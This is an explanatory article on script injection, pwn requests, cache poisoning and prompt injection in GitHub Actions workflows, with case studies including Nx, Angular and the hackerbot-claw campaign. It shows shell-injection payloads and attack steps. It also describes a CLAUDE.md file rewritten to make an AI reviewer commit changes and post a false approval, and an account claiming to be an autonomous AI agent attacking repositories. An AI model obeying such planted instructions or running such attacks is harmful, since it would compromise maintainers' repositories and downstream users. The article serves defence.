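# Script injection and prompt injection in CI pipelines: which defences carry over

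## What runs when someone opens an issue or a pull request?

GitHub is a website where programmers keep source code, report faults in it and propose changes to it. When something happens in a project, GitHub's automation service, GitHub Actions, starts a machine and runs tasks that the project's owners defined in advance. Most often, the machine builds and tests the software. Programmers call this continuous integration, or CI, and also use the name loosely for other automated tasks in a project.

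Anyone with an account can open an issue or a pull request on a public project, so much of the text that reaches its CI pipeline comes from strangers. Security researchers have warned since 2020 that a carelessly written CI task can run part of this text as a command. Many projects now also pass the text to a language model, and some let the model act on the project with the owners' credentials.

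The service went from running about 23 million jobs a day in early 2024 to 71 million a day after GitHub rebuilt the system behind it, according to GitHub's own figures, reported in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* (Houwing, 2026). Public projects used 11.5 billion minutes of machine time in 2025, 35% more than the year before.

### One pull request, from fork to result

A GitHub repository holds a project's files and the history of every change to them. The people who look after it are called maintainers. A stranger who wants to fix a bug makes a personal copy of the repository, called a fork, and changes the code there on a branch, which is a named line of changes. The stranger then opens a pull request, asking the maintainers to merge that branch into the original repository.

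When someone opens a pull request, GitHub looks in the repository's `.github/workflows` folder for workflows that respond to that event. A workflow is a file that lists the events that start it (its triggers) and the steps GitHub Actions should then run. It groups the steps into jobs, and each job runs on a machine called a runner. GitHub supplies Linux, Windows and macOS virtual machines as runners, and owners can connect their own machines.

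A simple test job might have three steps, which copy the code onto the runner, install the libraries it depends on, and run the tests. GitHub then shows a pass or a failure on the pull request's page, where the maintainers see it before deciding whether to merge.

By this point the stranger's code has already run on the runner, possibly before any maintainer has read it. This is intended, because testing a program requires running it. The stranger can put commands in many places, and GitHub Security Lab, the company's security research team, points to build scripts, new tests, and the hooks that some packages run during installation. With the ordinary `pull_request` trigger, the stranger can even change the workflow file, because GitHub takes it from the merge commit, a trial merge of the proposed changes into the project.

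Inspecting the code in advance would defeat the purpose of automatic testing, so GitHub limits what the job can access. A `pull_request` run from a fork gets a read-only token and no secrets. Since 2021, GitHub has also required a maintainer to approve runs from first-time contributors, though GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* says such approval is meant to prevent abuse of free computing time.

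### What a job can reach

GitHub creates a credential at the start of each job, the workflow token, which workflow files refer to as `GITHUB_TOKEN`. If the token has the necessary permissions, a step can use it to post a comment, add a label, change files or publish a release. The token works only for the repository that contains the workflow, and it expires when the job ends.

What the token can do depends partly on the age of the project. Early tokens could read and write almost everything in the repository. In 2021 GitHub added a `permissions` setting that lets workflow authors narrow the token's rights, and in February 2023 GitHub made read-only access the default. But as Houwing points out, the new default applied only to new organisations and repositories, and older ones had to opt in. In *Keeping your GitHub Actions and workflows secure Part 2*, Lobacevski (2021) warned that the token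 sits in the runner's memory even if no step mentions it, so hostile code in the job may be able to get at it.

Secrets are credentials that maintainers store with GitHub for their workflows to use. The *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, mentions passwords for cloud providers and tokens for package registries, the public sites from which other people install software. These credentials often last a long time, so a thief can keep using a stolen one until somebody revokes it. With a registry token, the thief can publish a malicious release under the project's name. GitHub blanks out secrets in its logs, which guards against accidental leaks but not against code that prints a secret in altered form.

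Many steps call an action, a packaged program that someone else may have written. GitHub's Marketplace lists more than 30,000 of them. An action runs inside the job, so its code can access much of what the job can. Workflows usually refer to an action by a version label, which whoever controls the action can move to different code. GitHub (2025) therefore recommends specifying an exact commit, a saved state of the code with a fixed identifier, and lets administrators require this.

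The last shared resource is the build cache. Downloading the same libraries for every run is slow, so one run can save them for later runs to restore. GitHub restores the files as they are. An outsider who can influence a run that saves to the cache can therefore plant a file that a more privileged workflow, such as the one that publishes releases, later restores and uses. Security researchers call this cache poisoning.

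Until June 2026, GitHub let every run write to the cache, including runs that any stranger could start. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced that a run can now restore files but not save them if it uses the cache of the default branch (the project's main line of code) and people other than collaborators can trigger it. Ordinary `pull_request` runs can still save, because they write to a separate part of the cache. Maintainers can turn off the restriction for a particular workflow.

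### Three triggers

With a read-only token, a workflow could not do harmless chores such as labelling a pull request from a fork or commenting on it, because both require write access. In 2020 GitHub added two triggers to solve this, `pull_request_target` and `workflow_run`. The table compares how these and the ordinary trigger handle a pull request from a fork.

| Trigger | Whose code the run uses by default | Secrets available? | Can the token write? |
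|---|---|---|---|
| `pull_request` | The stranger's changes merged into the project, including the stranger's version of the workflow file | No | No |
| `pull_request_target` | The project's own default branch | Yes | Yes, unless maintainers narrow it |
| `workflow_run` | The project's own default branch | Yes | Yes, unless maintainers narrow it |

The first row changes when the pull request comes from a branch in the same repository. The run can then have secrets and write access, on the reasoning that its author already has permission to change the project.

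By default, `pull_request_target` is safe because it runs only the maintainers' code. It becomes unsafe when a workflow fetches a stranger's code and runs it with the project's privileges, a mistake known as a pwn request. Old branches were also a weakness, because a stranger could open a pull request against any branch and GitHub would use that branch's workflow file, even if the maintainers had already fixed the file on the default branch. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) announced a change that prevents this from December 8, 2025.

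`workflow_run` starts a workflow when another one has started or finished. GitHub (2020) presented it as a way to analyse the results of a pull request and post comments about them. An unprivileged workflow builds the stranger's code and saves the results in a file called an artifact. A second workflow, with write access, reads the artifact and posts the comment. The artifact still comes from a workflow that ran the stranger's code. GitHub Security Lab considers it safe to read a pull request number or a test report from the artifact, but not to run a program from it.

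A privileged trigger, such as `pull_request_target`, lets an outsider start a workflow that can use secrets or has write access. In November 2026, GitHub announced that it would block `pull_request_target` by default in public repositories from December 2, unless a policy explicitly allows it (*pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026). Private repositories keep the old behaviour.

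The block does not extend to workflows started by issues or comments, which can also hold privileges. An issue is a post in a project's list of bugs and requests. GitHub has one trigger for issues (`issues`) and another for comments on issues or pull requests (`issue_comment`). *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization* (Fiedler and Larson, 2026) explains that anyone who can comment can set off an `issue_comment` workflow, which runs with the repository's token and secrets. A stranger can do this without supplying any code.

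### The text an outsider controls

GitHub gives every workflow run a record of the event that started it, called the `github` context. A workflow can insert a value from this record with an expression such as `${{ github.event.issue.title }}`, which stands for the issue's title. GitHub replaces the expression with the text before the step runs. The text may end up in a condition, a setting for an action or a shell script. In a shell script, part of the text can run as a command, which is called script injection.

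Some values in the record are hard for an outsider to abuse, among them the name of the target repository, the number of a pull request and the hash that identifies a commit. GitHub's *Script injections* gives the endings of the field names that deserve suspicion: `body`, `default_branch`, `email`, `head_ref`, `label`, `message`, `name`, `page_name`, `ref` and `title`. In terms of what a stranger can write, they include:

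- the title and body of an issue or a pull request, and the body of a comment;
- the name of the branch a pull request comes from (`head_ref`), the name of the fork's default branch, and the `label` that joins the fork owner's name to the branch name;
- the message of a commit, and the name and email address of its author;
- the name of a page in the project's wiki, where outsiders may edit it.

A stranger can control branch names and email addresses as well as issue titles. Branch names and email addresses are easier to overlook because they look like identifiers with a strict format, but Lobacevski found the formats much looser than they appear. A branch name cannot contain a space or a colon, but it can contain quotation marks and other characters that have a special meaning in a shell. The internet standards for email addresses allow similar characters, so an address can contain a command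 and still receive mail.

File names belong on the list too, although a workflow usually gets them from the code or from a separate request to GitHub. Whoever opens a pull request chooses the names of any files it adds, and Git allows almost any character in them. A workflow that checks only the changed files therefore starts with a list of names that a stranger may have written.

### When a language model reads the text

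In a model-driven workflow, a language model reads text from the repository, and its answers or actions have effects. Two common kinds are the triage bot, which sorts new issues, and the review bot, which comments on the lines a pull request adds or removes. Other workflows have a model write code, look for the cause of a failed test or help prepare a release. Maintainers often install the model as an action, such as Anthropic's `claude-code-action`, OpenAI's `codex-action` or Google's `run-gemini-cli`.

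*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a triage bot adapted from the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. When someone opens an issue, the first job inserts the issue's title and body into the prompt sent to a language model, along with the maintainers' request to choose suitable labels. The model returns a list of labels in a fixed format, and a second job attaches them to the issue. One setting controls which GitHub users can trigger the model, and in this example it allows everyone. The bot would be much less useful with a stricter setting, because strangers write many of the issues it has to sort.

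Some bots only return text, while others are agents, which are language models that can use tools. According to Wang and colleagues, an agent in a workflow may be able to read and edit files, run shell commands, post comments, apply labels and send other requests to GitHub. Because it runs inside the job, it may also inherit the job's token and other credentials. Besides the event record, it can read source files, test logs and the output of earlier steps.

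Running a commercial model usually requires a key from its provider, and maintainers normally store that key as a secret. A `pull_request` run from a fork has no access to secrets. Maintainers who want a bot to review outside contributions therefore have a reason to choose a privileged trigger, even if the bot never needs to change the project.

Many agents also load an instruction file from the repository before they begin, often `CLAUDE.md` for Anthropic's Claude Code or `AGENTS.md` for Codex and several other tools. In this text file, the project's owners explain how to run the tests, which coding style to follow, and so on. A pull request can change it like any other file, so if the job has fetched the pull request's version of the code, the agent may load instructions written by a stranger.

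Prompt injection occurs when a language model follows instructions in text that its operators gave it only as data. For example, an issue might contain a request for the triage bot to do something its maintainers never intended. A bot that can only return text can do harm only through later steps that use its output, but an agent with a shell or a write-capable token may carry out the request itself.

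## How does outside text become a command in an ordinary workflow?

A workflow step can contain a short shell script after the keyword `run`. A shell is a program that reads commands as text and runs them. Script injection requires only an expression such as `${{ github.event.issue.title }}` inside such a script, and it doesn't need a language model.

Lobacevski gives a one-line example that prints an issue's title in the log:

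```yaml
- run: echo "${{ github.event.issue.title }}"
```

The `echo` command only prints the text that follows it. GitHub Actions carries out the step in this order:

1. It replaces the expression with the issue's title.
2. It saves the result on the runner as a temporary script.
3. It starts the shell, which reads the script and runs it.

If the title is `Crash at startup`, the temporary script contains `echo "Crash at startup"` and the log shows the title. But a stranger could choose the title `Crash"; echo "hello`, which produces this script:

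```bash
echo "Crash"; echo "hello"
```

The quotation mark in the title ends the string that the maintainers opened. The semicolon ends the first command, so the rest of the title runs as a second one. The shell receives only the finished script, which has no record of which characters came from the maintainers and which from the stranger.

GitHub's documentation gives a similar example, in which a script checks whether a pull request's title begins with "octocat". A title with a quotation mark in the right place, followed by a command to list files, makes the runner list the files in its working folder in the log. An attacker could use the same method to run any other command that the runner can execute.

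Switching between single and double quotation marks does not help. GitHub's *Code injection*, a help page for its code scanner CodeQL, shows a vulnerable script that puts a comment between single quotation marks. The comment's author can close these as easily as double ones. Inside double quotation marks, an attacker does not have to close the string, because the shell runs any command between backticks. A filter that removed only quotation marks would therefore miss some attacks.

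The damage depends on the trigger, and workflows that respond to issues and comments can give an attacker much more to steal than a `pull_request` run from a fork. The workflow token's short life offers little protection because, as Lobacevski points out, an attacker can have a server ready to use it within a fraction of a second, for example to change the project's files or releases. Attackers were still exploiting the flaw in April 2026, when, according to Fiedler and Larson, one comment on a pull request to the Python project elementary-data led to a malicious release.

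### Keeping the text out of the script

The standard fix passes the text to the shell in an environment variable, a named value that a program can look up while it runs:

```yaml
- env:
    TITLE: ${{ github.event.issue.title }}
  run: echo "$TITLE"
```

GitHub Actions still replaces the expression, but the title now goes into the variable `TITLE`. The temporary script contains exactly what the maintainers wrote, `echo "$TITLE"`. The shell parses this line, working out where each string and command begins and ends, before it looks up the title and passes it to `echo`. It does not parse the title as part of the script, so `echo` prints a quotation mark or semicolon in the title like any other character.

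The quotation marks around `$TITLE` provide a smaller protection by stopping the shell from splitting the title at its spaces. Without them, a stranger could supply extra arguments to a command. Lobacevski recommends quoting as good practice in any shell script.

The fix is easy to undo in the next line. GitHub's *Code injection* shows a script that stores the outside text in a variable but then reads the variable with another `${{ }}` expression. GitHub Actions fills in that expression before the shell starts, so the text still ends up in the script. The table shows what each version does when the title is `Crash"; echo "hello`.

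| What the maintainers write after `run:` | What the shell receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `echo "${{ github.event.issue.title }}"` | `echo "Crash"; echo "hello"` | The title runs a second command |
| `echo "${{ env.TITLE }}"` | `echo "Crash"; echo "hello"` | The title runs a second command |
| `echo "$TITLE"` | `echo "$TITLE"` | The shell prints the title |

The second and third versions define `TITLE` the same way, so a reviewer could easily take either for the fixed one. The same rule applies to JavaScript steps, which should read the variable through `process.env`.

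Maintainers can also give the text to an action as a setting. GitHub Actions does not build a shell script from the setting, so this particular injection cannot occur. The action's own code then determines what happens to the text.

### Text that a later program evaluates

Passing outside text through an environment variable protects only the script that reads the variable. If a later program pastes the value into code, the flaw returns, as happened in some of the earliest public examples.

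*Hack this repository* (Alberts, 2020) describes three deliberately vulnerable challenges that GitHub Security Lab wrote for a hacking contest at EkoParty, a Latin American security conference, in September 2020. Of the almost 400 teams in the contest, 35 solved all three. In the last challenge, a workflow in a public repository copied each new issue into a private repository. A second workflow there put the issue's title and body into environment variables, as the standard fix requires, and started a Python program. If the title contained the words "very important", the program pasted the body into a shell command meant to save it to a file. Players could therefore run commands in a private repository that they had no permission to change. Their goal was to get a secret from the workflow.

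Lobacevski soon found similar mistakes in actions that real projects used. Atlassian, which makes the issue tracker Jira, published an action called `gajira-comment` that copied GitHub comments to Jira. Maintainers passed it the comment as a setting, with no shell script involved. But the action had its own small template language and evaluated anything between double braces. GitHub Actions inserted the comment first, and then the action searched the result for templates. If someone commented `{{ 1 + 1 }}`, Jira received 2.

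This is double evaluation. The sum is harmless, but the template engine could run any JavaScript on the runner. Atlassian had designed the feature so that only the workflow's author would write templates and the action itself would look up the comment. But the action's documentation mistakenly told users to write GitHub's `${{ }}` expressions instead, so outside text became part of the template.

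A related action for creating Jira tickets, `gajira-create`, had the same flaw. Its template language was undocumented, so users had little reason to suspect that the action would evaluate their text again. GitHub Security Lab reported that flaw to Atlassian on October 14, 2020, less than three weeks after the contest, and Atlassian fixed it a week later. According to the CVE Program's *CVE-2020-14189* (2020), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, every version of `gajira-comment` before 2.0.2 was vulnerable. One exposed project was `boundary-ui`, a repository of the software company HashiCorp, where GitHub Security Lab found a workflow that passed comments to the action. Someone reviewing only that workflow file would have had trouble spotting the problem, because the second evaluation happened in Atlassian's code.

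GitHub ran another public exercise in March 2021, with more steps between the comment and the command. Nearly 350 players started with read-only access to a private repository and had to gain write access. GitHub (2021) reported that 54 succeeded, the fastest in an hour and 40 minutes.

The workflow kept each new comment in an environment variable and printed it in the log. A runner searches printed output for specially formatted lines called workflow commands, one of which could set a value for later steps to read. A player could write such a line in a comment and replace a value that should have been the comment's ID. The next step used an expression to paste that value into a JavaScript program. A reviewer who followed only the environment variable would have found it safe. GitHub advised switching off workflow commands before printing outside text, using a random token that an attacker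 cannot guess.

### Running a stranger's code with the project's credentials

In a pwn request, a stranger supplies a program and the workflow runs it. GitHub Security Lab described the flaw in the first post of its series on securing GitHub Actions. According to an archived index of the lab's research, the post appeared between October 20, 2020 and January 28, 2021, within six months of the launch of `pull_request_target`.

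By then the lab was finding pwn requests in real projects. A December 2020 report, *GHSL-2020-317* (Lobacevski, 2020), describes a workflow in `gpuweb/cts`, a set of tests for a web graphics standard, that fetched and ran code from forks. This could have let a stranger change the repository or steal its secrets. Douglas counts 84 vulnerable workflows that the lab had disclosed, including pwn requests and script injections, in *Keeping GitHub Action workflows secure*.

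GitHub introduced `pull_request_target` for labels and comments, but according to its documentation, developers often use it to test outside contributions in a job that has secrets. The tests may, for example, download packages from a private registry. To test a contribution this way, developers add a line that makes the checkout action, which copies code onto the runner, fetch the pull request instead of the project's own code.

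If the next step is `make test`, the `make` program reads its instructions from a file called the Makefile, which now comes from the pull request. Any commands the stranger put in that file run with the project's token and secrets. Copying the code onto the runner does not execute any of it, so the workflow is exploitable only if a later step does.

Some maintainers switched to `pull_request_target` without adding the extra line. GitHub Security Lab calls the resulting workflows broken but not vulnerable. These workflows test the project's existing code, not the contribution, each time someone opens a pull request.

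A workflow that names no secrets is still exposed, because the stranger's code may be able to take the workflow token from the runner's memory. When the lab published its post, the checkout action also saved the token to disk by default, where any later program in the job could read it. The `persist-credentials` setting could turn this off, but the token was still in memory.

GitHub Security Lab warned in the fourth post of the series that a stranger's code could poison the build cache even if the token had no permissions. GitHub's restrictions of June 2026 blocked this attack by default.

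In the same month, GitHub changed the checkout action to block the most common forms of pwn request. GitHub (2026) announced in *Safer pull_request_target defaults for GitHub Actions checkout* that version 7 would not fetch a fork's pull request under `pull_request_target`, or under `workflow_run` when a pull request had started the preceding workflow. GitHub planned to extend the change to older supported versions in July, except in workflows that specify an exact release. The action still fetches a fork's code in a workflow started by a comment, and a script can fetch the code directly with Git. Maintainers can also turn off the check with `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout`, a name GitHub chose so that reviewers would notice the setting.

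According to the lab's first post, a privileged workflow can safely fetch a stranger's code "when the PR contents are treated as passive data", meaning that they are "not in a position of influence over the build/testing process". The post's examples are searching the files for a piece of text, comparing them with the project's version, and reformatting them.

Whether the principle holds depends on the program that handles the files. A text search does not run what it finds, but a formatter might load a configuration file from the same pull request. GitHub warns in its current documentation that configuration files can also cause code to run, even without an obvious build step. Maintainers who rely on the principle therefore have to know what each of their tools does with the files it opens.

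### Asking a maintainer to approve the code

The lab's simplest remedy is to use the ordinary `pull_request` trigger whenever a workflow needs neither secrets nor write access. As a stopgap for workflows that do need them, the lab suggests running the job only after someone has given the pull request a label such as "safe to test". Outsiders cannot add labels, so a maintainer has to look at the code first.

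Besides the chance that the maintainer overlooks something, the lab's first post describes a race condition, a flaw that depends on which of two events happens first. A stranger opens a harmless pull request, waits for the label, and then adds a new commit to the branch before the job starts. The job then runs code that no maintainer has read. The lab therefore recommended the label only until maintainers could put a proper fix in place.

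According to the fourth post, the race arises because a workflow that fetches a branch by name gets whatever the branch contains at that moment. GitHub's record of the labelling event includes the hash of the latest commit at that point. The hash always identifies the same code, so a workflow can use it to fetch that commit and ignore later ones. A stranger could still add a commit after the maintainer reads the code but before the maintainer adds the label. Maintainers can close this small gap by checking that the labelled commit is the one they reviewed.

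Approval by comment is weaker. Some projects let a maintainer start the tests by commenting on the pull request, but the record of a comment does not include the commit's hash. The workflow has to look up the latest commit itself, and the stranger can replace the code in the meantime. The lab found that two common checks fail to prevent this:

- Checking who wrote the comment does not help, because a trusted maintainer really did write it.
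- Comparing the time of the last commit with the time of the comment does not help either, because the author of a commit can forge its date.

### Splitting the workflow in two

The lab's lasting fix for a workflow that must both run a stranger's code and write to the project is to split it in two. An unprivileged workflow runs the code and saves the results in an artifact, and a privileged workflow acts on those results, so the stranger's code and the project's credentials are never on the same runner. GitHub added `workflow_run` for this design, and some projects now also use the design with language models.

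The two workflows have to share some information. In the lab's example, the second workflow needs the pull request number to know where to comment, but the `workflow_run` event record does not include it, so the first workflow writes the number to a file in the artifact. The lab acknowledges that this is extra work. It considers `pull_request_target` without a checkout a reasonable shortcut for a workflow that only has to comment and never needs the changed code.

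An outsider can start a project's second workflow even if it is set to follow one that runs only when the project publishes a release. Some maintainers assumed this setup kept outsiders out, since they cannot publish releases. But an outsider can open a pull request that edits the first workflow so that it also runs on pull requests. GitHub runs the edited version without privileges, and when it finishes, the second workflow starts with its full privileges. The fourth post recommends limiting which branches can trigger the second workflow and checking which event started the first.

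Those limits suit a workflow that should never respond to outsiders. If the second workflow comments on contributions from forks, strangers must be able to start it, so its safety depends on how it handles the artifact. A stranger's code can put anything in that file. The first post states, "Artifacts resulting from untrusted PR data are themselves untrusted", and a privileged workflow should treat them that way.

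For the second workflow, this means unpacking the artifact in a temporary folder, where its files cannot overwrite the project's own, and checking each value before using it. The lab's example converts the file's contents to a number before posting the comment. A stranger who changes that value can make the comment fail or appear in the wrong place, but cannot run a command.

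## Why are these flaws still being exploited years after the first warnings?

GitHub Security Lab had published basic remedies for script injection and pwn requests by the end of 2021, but developers kept writing new workflows with the same flaws. Nx and Angular, two widely used JavaScript projects, each added such a workflow in the second half of 2025. Both workflows looked harmless because they held no secrets.

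### Nx: the title check

Nx is a build tool that people install about six million times a week from npm, the main JavaScript package registry. On August 21, 2025, its maintainers merged a workflow that checked whether pull request titles followed the project's format. One line allowed script injection through the title, and because the workflow used `pull_request_target`, an injected command ran with the project's privileges.

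Adnan Khan, a security researcher, pointed out the flaw on X about six hours after the merge. The maintainers saw his post the next afternoon and removed the workflow from the main branch within half an hour. They explain in their advisory, which OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* reproduces, that they did so out of caution. They understood that a title could run a command, but not how this could expose secrets, because the workflow had none. They also switched on CodeQL, which reported no critical flaws, but by then the faulty workflow had been gone from the main branch for seven minutes.

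Older branches still contained it. On August 24 an attacker opened a pull request that, the maintainers believe, targeted one of these branches, and GitHub ran the branch's own copy of the workflow. The attack then went through these steps:

1. The command in the title took the workflow token.
2. The attacker used the token to create a branch in which a malicious script replaced one of the project's CI scripts.
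3. The attacker used the token again to start the project's publishing workflow on that branch.
4. The publishing workflow, which held Nx's npm token, ran the malicious script, and the script sent the npm token to the attacker.
5. The attacker deleted branches and records of the runs.

Nx's post-mortem, Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, lists three conditions that made this possible. The title check was flawed. The token had write access, an old default that the repository had never changed. And the setting that let maintainers start the publishing workflow by hand also let a program start it through GitHub's API. Nx had protected its main branch against direct changes, and that protection held, but the attacker needed only a new branch.

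Two days later, the attacker used the npm token to publish eight malicious versions of `nx` and several malicious versions of related packages. When someone installed one, a script searched the computer for credentials and posted what it found in a public repository under the victim's GitHub account. It also tried to use AI tools already on the computer, such as Claude and Gemini, to help search. Some victims had no projects that used Nx and had only opened a code editor with the Nx extension, which downloaded the latest version of the package to check its version number.

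npm removed most of the malicious versions after about four hours. Nx's recent releases carried provenance, a signed record of where a package was built, and the malicious ones did not. This told the maintainers that the packages had not come from their pipeline, but npm does not stop people from installing packages without provenance.

According to Strumpflohner, Nx's critical mistake was letting anyone who got into the repository publish to npm. Instead of storing an npm token, the company now uses trusted publishing, in which npm accepts releases from a specified workflow. A person must approve each release with a second login factor, and a maintainer must approve every workflow run that an outside contributor starts. The company also updated all its old branches and published instructions for reporting flaws privately.

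Trusted publishing on its own would not have been enough. Microsoft (2026) reported in June that attackers had compromised the CI pipeline of a Red Hat project and released malicious versions of 32 npm packages through its legitimate publishing workflow. Those packages had authentic provenance. An attacker who controls the workflow doesn't need to steal a token from it, so the human approval step is an important part of Nx's fix.

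### Angular: from a read-only token to a bot's credentials

Nx's title check had a token that could write to the repository. In December 2025, Khan found a more restricted workflow in a repository of development tools for Angular, Google's web application framework. His *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* (2026) explains that the test workflow printed information about each pull request, including its branch name, so a stranger could run a command by putting it in that name. But the workflow used no secrets, and its token was read-only.

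Khan writes that most developers, himself included, thought this arrangement was secure until he published his research on cache poisoning in 2024. Restricting the workflow token does not protect the cache, because the runner saves files to it with a different credential.

An attacker could not directly overwrite a saved cache entry, but could replace it once GitHub had deleted it. GitHub allows each repository 10 GB of cache by default and deletes the least recently used entries when the total exceeds that. It used to do this about once a day, so an attacker would have had to come back later, at greater risk of being noticed. On November 20, 2025, GitHub began deleting the excess immediately. As Khan explains, an attacker could now fill the cache with junk, wait a moment for GitHub to delete the real entries, and save malicious replacements, all in one run.

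Khan did this with a tool he had written for the purpose. A scheduled workflow in the same repository updated the project's dependencies. It restored its JavaScript libraries from the cache and had an access token for `angular-robot`, a bot account the Angular team used for routine changes. The scheduled workflow restored Khan's files, and he received the bot's token the next day.

The token could not change code in Angular's main repository, where the bot could do little more than edit labels. Google's reward programme pays most for flaws that let an attacker tamper with the software its users receive, so Khan looked for a way to get further. He did not test the rest of the attack, since that would have meant changing Angular's main branch, but he described how it could work:

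1. The bot regularly opens pull requests that update the actions Angular uses. An attacker waits until a maintainer has approved one.
2. The attacker uses the bot's token to replace the approved change with one that points to a malicious copy of an action. Angular's automation normally cancels approvals when a pull request changes, but it made an exception for this bot.
3. A maintainer merges the pull request without noticing the change.
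4. The malicious action runs in Angular's pipeline and takes a private key with administrative rights over the repository. The attacker can then switch off the branch protections and add code to the main branch.

The third step depends on a person, and Khan argued that maintainers were unlikely to check whether a long commit identifier belonged to the official action. Google's panel found this convincing, classed the report as a supply chain compromise of a flagship project, and paid $31,337.

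Google disabled the workflow one day after Khan reported it and two days after a developer added it. Attackers did not use the flaw against Angular's users. GitHub's June 2026 cache restrictions now block the first part of the route by default.

Khan believes he would have received nothing if he had shown only that he could run a harmless command in the test workflow. He advises other researchers to prove how far a flaw reaches, and maintainers to design their pipelines so that one small mistake cannot spread.

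### hackerbot-claw: seven projects in ten days

The next case involved simpler techniques. Between February 21 and March 2, 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw attacked at least seven public projects. The account described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, said it worked from an index of 47 kinds of workflow flaw, and asked for donations in cryptocurrency. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) reconstructs the campaign from pull requests and build logs. Sharma wrote it for StepSecurity, a company that sells protection for GitHub Actions.

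| Project | What the account controlled | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go, a list of Go software | A program that checked contributions | Its code ran and stole a workflow token with write access |
| Akri, a cloud computing project | A script that updated version numbers | Its code ran |
| Trivy, a security scanner | An action that prepared the runner | Its code ran and stole a long-lived access token |
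| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | The name of a branch | Its code probably ran, because a step that should take milliseconds took over two and a half minutes |
| Datadog's datadog-iac-scanner | The names of files | Its code probably ran, after a similar delay |
| RustPython, a version of Python | The name of a branch | An injected command started but failed before it could fetch the main program |
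| ambient-code's platform | The instruction file `CLAUDE.md` | An AI reviewer refused to follow the instructions |

Sharma's totals for the successful attacks range from four to six of the seven. Judging by the table, injected commands certainly ran in four projects and probably in two more.

The attacks on awesome-go, Akri and Trivy were pwn requests. Those on Microsoft, Datadog and RustPython were script injections through branch names and file names. The account opened six pull requests against awesome-go in 18 hours. The first four failed for technical reasons and the last two worked.

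The workflows at Akri, Microsoft and Datadog started when someone posted a particular comment on a pull request. Akri's and Datadog's did not check who wrote it, so any GitHub user could start them. Datadog fixed its workflows within nine hours by limiting the comment command to project members and owners, moving outside text into environment variables, and making the workflow token read-only in eight workflow files.

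Trivy, a popular scanner from Aqua Security, suffered the most damage. Many companies run it in their CI pipelines to find vulnerable software. On February 28, hackerbot-claw opened a pull request that changed an action in Trivy's repository, and a workflow using `pull_request_target` fetched and ran the changed version. The workflow had access to a personal access token, which acts for a GitHub account and can remain valid long after a job ends.

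Nineteen minutes after the workflow started, someone used this token to change the project's front page. According to Aqua Security's account, which Sharma summarises, the attacker also made the repository private, renamed it and put an empty one in its place. The attacker deleted the releases from version 0.27.0 to 0.69.1 and uploaded a suspicious file, as part of Trivy's extension, to a marketplace for code editor extensions. Aqua Security removed the flawed workflow, revoked the token used for the extension and restored the repository. It said people who had installed Trivy through a package manager or as a container image should not be affected.

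Attackers also compromised `trivy-action`, the packaged action that runs the scanner in other projects' workflows. CrowdStrike's *From Scanner to Stealer* reports that the attackers moved 76 of the action's 77 version labels to code that stole credentials.

### The attempt to steer an AI reviewer

The attack on ambient-code's project used instructions to a model instead of a shell command. The project used Claude Code to review pull requests, and its workflow included an instruction to read `CLAUDE.md` first. hackerbot-claw opened a pull request that replaced the file's 109 lines with instructions to edit the project's README, commit the edit, and post a comment saying that the pull request was approved.

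The workflow had most of the weaknesses that a pwn request exploits. It used `pull_request_target`, fetched the stranger's version of the files, and gave the job a token that could write to the repository. A setting let any GitHub user start the review, although Anthropic's documentation warns against this. The log contained a warning that the workflow was skipping its usual check on the user's permissions.

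Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged the instructions as an attack and began its review with a warning to the maintainers. The account then opened a second pull request, in which the instructions looked like ordinary review guidelines, and the model refused those too. It advised the maintainers to require human review of any change to `CLAUDE.md`.

Sharma calls the model's detection the only defence that held in the whole campaign, but the workflow also limited the model to a short list of GitHub commands for reading pull requests, listing issues and posting comments. A model that followed the instructions could not have edited or committed anything, though it could have posted the false approval as a comment. Two refusals by one model are too few to show how often such an attack would fail.

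### Commands that maintainers could not see

On October 29, 2026, Zvika Babo and Gabi Nakibly of the security company Radware reported another campaign against public repositories in *Inside a GitHub Supply Chain Attack Campaign*. The attackers put shell commands in issues, pull requests and comments and tried to extract data from CI pipelines. The researchers found evidence that commands had run. *83 hidden commands in GitHub issues and PRs targeted CI* (rulestack, 2026) puts the campaign at 83 posts in 61 repositories.

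The attackers hid the commands in HTML that GitHub does not display, so a maintainer can read an issue on the website and see nothing unusual. A workflow receives the full text, including the hidden commands.

Reading every new issue before acting on it doesn't protect a maintainer, because the workflow usually starts as soon as the issue appears. The maintainer may not see the command even afterwards. The rulestack developers responded by checking the workflow files instead, with a 30-line program that looks for the underlying mistake.

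### Why reviewers miss the danger

Nx requires the owners of each part of its code to approve changes, and the title check passed this review. A reviewer could have spotted the script injection in the file, but much of what made it damaging was outside it. The token's write access came from an old repository setting, and the npm token belonged to another workflow. In Angular's case, the bot's credentials were also in another workflow, which shared a cache with the test.

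This is why "it holds no secrets" was a poor test of a job's safety. The test covers what a job is given at the start, but not what the job can change for later jobs or which other workflows it can trigger. To check those, a reviewer has to look at the whole repository.

Old branches caused a similar mistake when Nx tried to fix the flaw. The maintainers deleted the workflow from the main branch, which seemed to fix the flaw completely. They did not learn that it remained in old branches until August 27, when they reproduced the attack. In December 2025, GitHub stopped `pull_request_target` from using workflow files from old branches, but a project may still have old settings that nobody has looked at for years.

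Most of hackerbot-claw's targets need no such explanation. Their workflows ran a stranger's code or pasted a stranger's text into a script, and some of the tokens an attacker could reach had far more permissions than the job needed. The token in awesome-go's quality check, for example, could change the repository's files. Sharma also credits Thierry Abaléa of Shipfox with confirming that several of the targeted workflows were still vulnerable and reporting them to their maintainers. On March 3, 2026, a warning on the oss-security mailing list, archived by Openwall (2026), repeated GitHub Security Lab's old advice to use `pull_request` where possible.

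Maintainers also have less time to correct a mistake than they used to. Khan's automated search found Angular's flaw within about a day, and he posted publicly about Nx hours after the merge. Attackers can search the same way. Wiz's *Six Accounts, One Actor* describes prt-scan, a second AI-powered campaign against `pull_request_target`, which began three weeks before anyone noticed it. Google Cloud lists the same trigger among the ways the group TeamPCP broke into open source projects between February and May 2026.

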